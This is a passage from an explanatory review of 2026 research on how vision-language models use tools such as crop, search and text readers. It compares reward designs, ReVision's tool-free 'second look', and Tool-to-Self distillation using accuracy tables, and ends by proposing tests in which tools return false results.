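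During reinforcement learning, a correct answer loses some reward for each low-scoring tool call, or for every tool call if the question is tool-independent. If two attempts at a tool-independent question are both correct, but one makes no calls and the other makes one pointless crop, their advantages from this part of the reward are only about +0.04 and −0.04, respectively.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.31% to 68.13%, and tool calls fell by 15.38%, from 1.17 to 0.99 per question. But ordinary GRPO on the same data reached 67.98% with 1.13 calls per question, so the new reward added only 0.15 points of accuracy and cut calls by 12%.

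| Calls per question | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | New reward | Every call treated as redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-independent | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Tool-beneficial | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Challenging | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Tool-harmful | 2.24 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Ambiguous | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| *Accuracy on seven benchmarks* | 63.3% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 66.5% |

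With the new reward, the model makes about one call on every kind of question. It makes exactly as many calls as it did before training on questions it could answer without the tool. It has learned to stop cropping repeatedly but not to recognize when it doesn't need the tool, and Zhao, Wang and Yang acknowledge that a drop in repeated calls doesn't show that it can.

The last column shows a cruder variant that treated every call as redundant. It was more selective, calling tools almost three times as often on tool-beneficial questions as on tool-independent ones. But its accuracy on the tool-beneficial questions fell to 70.7%, compared with 77.2% under the full method.

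The full method helps most clearly on tool-harmful questions, where the model answered 102 of 166 correctly, compared with 79 under ordinary GRPO. It made fewer repeated crops, which presumably gave it fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The training may not carry over to other models. When Zhao, Wang and Yang applied it to a model that averaged only one tool call per two questions, the model stopped using its tool altogether, although its accuracy rose by about three points. They trained only with crops and didn't test their method on cases where an expert tool returns a wrong label.

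### A second look at the image

In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep a model using its own reasoning while it works with tools, but did not try to reduce the number of tool calls. They ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 11,572 questions about science, exams and general knowledge, with and without web search and Python. Tools raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, but 9.7% of all questions went from right to wrong, and the totals imply that about 12% went from wrong to right. Rerunning the model under the same conditions would also have changed some answers in both directions.

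With tools, the model also wrote 60 to 90% less reasoning per turn. Part of that drop occurs because tool calls split the reasoning into several turns, but reasoning per question also fell by 31 to 65% on five of the six benchmarks. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the model's own visual reasoning towards outside results. They don't claim that this shift causes the wrong answers. A model that uses Python for a calculation also has less reasoning to write out.

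One example does look like displacement. The model had to match longwall mining, a method of extracting whole seams, to part of a map. Without tools, it correctly chose a large area marked as ironstone workings. With tools, it ran five searches, found that fireclay occurs alongside coal and that coal is commonly mined by longwall, and inferred a wrong answer from these facts.

ReVision adds an action to the model's list of tools. When the model chooses this action, it writes a note on what it knows, what is uncertain and what it plans to do. A separate run of the same model, with all tools disabled, then receives the original image, the question, the history so far and the note. Its analysis goes back into the main trajectory. In the map question, the model used this action after three searches. The separate run compared a retrieved record about ironstone with the map and restored the right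 answer.

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 7.5 points, with only about 5% more reasoning text. To find out what caused the improvement, Pan and colleagues also tested a version in which the new action returned only a placeholder.

| Benchmark | No tools | Tools | Tools and placeholder | Tools and ReVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualSimpleQA | 55.2% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.1% |
| WikiVQABench | 74.4% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
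| WorldVQA | 36.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% | 40.9% |

On VisualSimpleQA, most of the gain came without a second look. The prompt for the new action advises the model to plan before searching and to return to the image when a search stalls, and that advice alone may have produced most of the gain. Small details also mattered. When the action only repeated the model's own note back to it, accuracy fell to 61.5% on VisualSimpleQA and 26.6% on WorldVQA, both well below ordinary tool use. On the other two benchmarks in the table, the second look accounts for most or all of the gain.

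A second model, Kimi-K2.5, also improved, gaining 2.3 to 2.6 points on three benchmarks. The model's tools were search and code, so the improvement hasn't been shown for perception tools.

The design has two weaknesses as a remedy for deference. The model takes a second look only if it first detects a possible problem, and the second look isn't independent because it starts from a history that already contains the misleading result. A fully separate attempt without tools avoids both weaknesses. Pan and colleagues tried merging one such attempt with an attempt that used tools. This scored 80.0% on VisualSimpleQA, better than ReVision, but it did worse on the other five benchmarks and required three times as much reasoning text.

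### Moving the tool's skill into the model

A model with no tools can't call them needlessly or believe their mistakes. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, use a text reader, a chart reader and an object detector only as training aids for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. The training has four parts:

1. They collect questions that the model gets wrong alone but right when it receives a tool's result. From these, the model learns by imitation to call the tools and also to predict what they will return.
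2. During reinforcement learning, the system runs each requested tool with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 600 steps. When it withholds the tool, the model has to write the result itself.
3. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight. The model earns a reward for a right answer and a smaller one for predicting the tool's result closely.
4. A copy of the model that can see the real result acts as a teacher, and the model learns to continue its reasoning as the copy would.

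This can work only if the detail a tool needs survives the model's image encoding. To check, Cui, Dong and colleagues shrink each image to the size the model receives, enlarge it again and run the tool on that copy. If the tool's result still corrects the answer, the information was there and the model failed to extract it. If not, training cannot recover the information, so they raise the image's resolution or drop the question.

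They first applied the check to ordinary tool training, counting the questions that the model could now answer without tools but that an otherwise identical model trained without tools still got wrong. Among questions where the detail survived encoding, these made up 19% at their peak and 14% by the end of training. Among questions where the detail was lost, they stayed at about 2%. With the full method, the share reached 42% where the detail survived.

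| Benchmark | Original model | Trained without tools | Tool-to-Self | Best tool-using model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5% | 73.3% | 85.2% | 88.2% (Mini-o3) |
| OCRBench | 69.7% | 75.1% | 81.2% | 88.2% (DeepEyesV2) |
| ChartQA | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 85.5% (Mini-o3) |
| MathVision | 22.7% | 23.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% (DeepEyesV2) |

Across eleven benchmarks, Tool-to-Self averaged 74.3%, compared with 70.8% for the model trained without tools. Its 12-point lead on V\* overstates the benefit, because training without tools had lowered that score by five points. A model that runs the real tools still scored higher on V\* and OCRBench, which depend on small details and text, but the finished Tool-to-Self model answers 3.6 times as fast. The improvement on MathVision suggests that the new skills help with more than reading. Adding a fourth tool would require its own round of training.

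The model may keep errors it learned from the tools even after the tools are removed. The third step rewards the model for matching the tool's result even when that result is wrong, and Cui, Dong and colleagues didn't filter out wrong results before reinforcement learning. If the text reader often mistakes 8 for 6 under glare, the model may learn the same mistake. The reward for right answers works against this. The researchers also deliberately included some invalid tool results in the imitation data, which may help. They don't measure how many of the tools' errors the model picked up. Such errors would be hard to find later, because turning off the tools would no longer expose them.

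The model also continues to write tool requests after training, but it generates the results itself. A user reading the trajectory could mistake these results for the output of a real text reader.

### The missing test with false results

None of the main experiments in these six studies tested a remedy with tools set up to return false results. The tests of the sceptical prompt and of VLA-Talker's fallback came closer, but both were incomplete.

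*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of text-only agents, shows why a fuller test needs a condition in which the tool returns nothing. One agent scored 44.8 out of 100 when its search tool returned relevant documents, 22.3 when it returned no results and 4.7 when it returned documents belonging to other questions. The agent did far worse with irrelevant documents than with no results, so it wasn't ignoring the documents that didn't fit. Comparing only the scores for relevant and irrelevant documents would show that bad results hurt, but not that the agent failed to ignore them.

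Researchers should test a VLM under the same three conditions with and without the remedy, and count accepted errors as well as lost answers. Suppose an agent calls a text reader on 100 signs that it can read unaided, the tool is wrong on 10 of them, and the agent accepts 4 of those errors. A gate that blocks 60% of the calls at random would leave about 4 wrong results, of which the agent would accept one or two. The agent would lose fewer answers, but its commission-error rate would still be 40%. The test also needs signs that only the text reader can read, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by ignoring every result.
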